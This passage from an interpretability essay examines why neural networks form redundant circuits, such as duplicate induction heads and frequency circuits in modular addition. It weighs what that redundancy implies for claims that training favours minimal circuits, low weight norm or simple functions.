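Adding the second solution raises accuracy by only 8 percentage points but cuts the loss to a tenth of its previous value. This drop in loss helps explain why training would produce both solutions even though they are redundant on most images. Deletion studies that report accuracy are likely to miss this kind of benefit, particularly in models that are already almost always right.

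Experiments on modular addition partly support the account. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) trained a two-layer network on a version of the task in which the input contained three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the frequencies one at a time, from strongest to weakest. In the experiments behind the low-hanging fruit post, circuits for different frequencies also formed in sequence, but two or three often appeared together. According to the post, this would be unlikely if the search were purely greedy.

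The account is more convincing for spare copies than for backups. It explains why several circuits for one job might form, but not why a circuit that formed separately would contribute less while another is working. It also explains little about how long the extra circuits last. According to the post, large circuits should survive in small models and in models that stop training early, while a network that runs short of parameters may overwrite old ones. In the grokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, weight decay gradually replaced an easily learned memorising circuit with one that generalised. The order in which circuits form therefore only partly determines the final network.

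### What remains of each claim

The claim that training finds the smallest circuit is false. The single-task model has eight induction heads, though a network with only one of them could also learn the task. This is better evidence than deletions in GPT-2, because the heads deleted there may have other functions. Someone could defend the claim by requiring the smaller circuit to match the original loss exactly, but then almost any part that helps on a few tokens would count as necessary, and deletion experiments could hardly ever contradict the claim.

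A soft penalty on the size of the circuit in use is harder to rule out because its effect could be weak or strong, but deletion experiments can set an upper limit on its strength. If a head remains once training has settled, the penalty for keeping it should be smaller than the amount by which it reduces the loss. Head 10.7 directly reduces the loss by about 0.01 nats per token, which gives a loose limit. Measuring the least useful heads in the same way would give a tighter one. Showing that a penalty exists would require comparing training runs that differ only in the pressure on size, as Sager and colleagues did by changing the learning rule.

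The other form of soft penalty applies to the smallest circuit that could compute the function, whether or not the network uses it. Redundancy hardly counts against this form. In Vaintrob and Hänni's proof, a wide network learns a function that a small circuit can compute by filling itself with near-copies of that circuit, so one would expect removable parts.

Redundancy also doesn't rule out a preference for low weight norm. Duplicate attention heads are some evidence that this preference is weak or that other pressures outweigh it, because each duplicate needs its own query and key weights, which add to the norm. Duplicate neurons in an ungated MLP are not evidence against the preference.

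Redundancy least affects the claim that networks tend to learn simple functions. Finding a spare head shows that a network could have computed nearly the same function with fewer parts, but it doesn't show how long the shortest description of that function is. Testing the claim would require comparing the functions that networks learn with other functions that fit the same training data.
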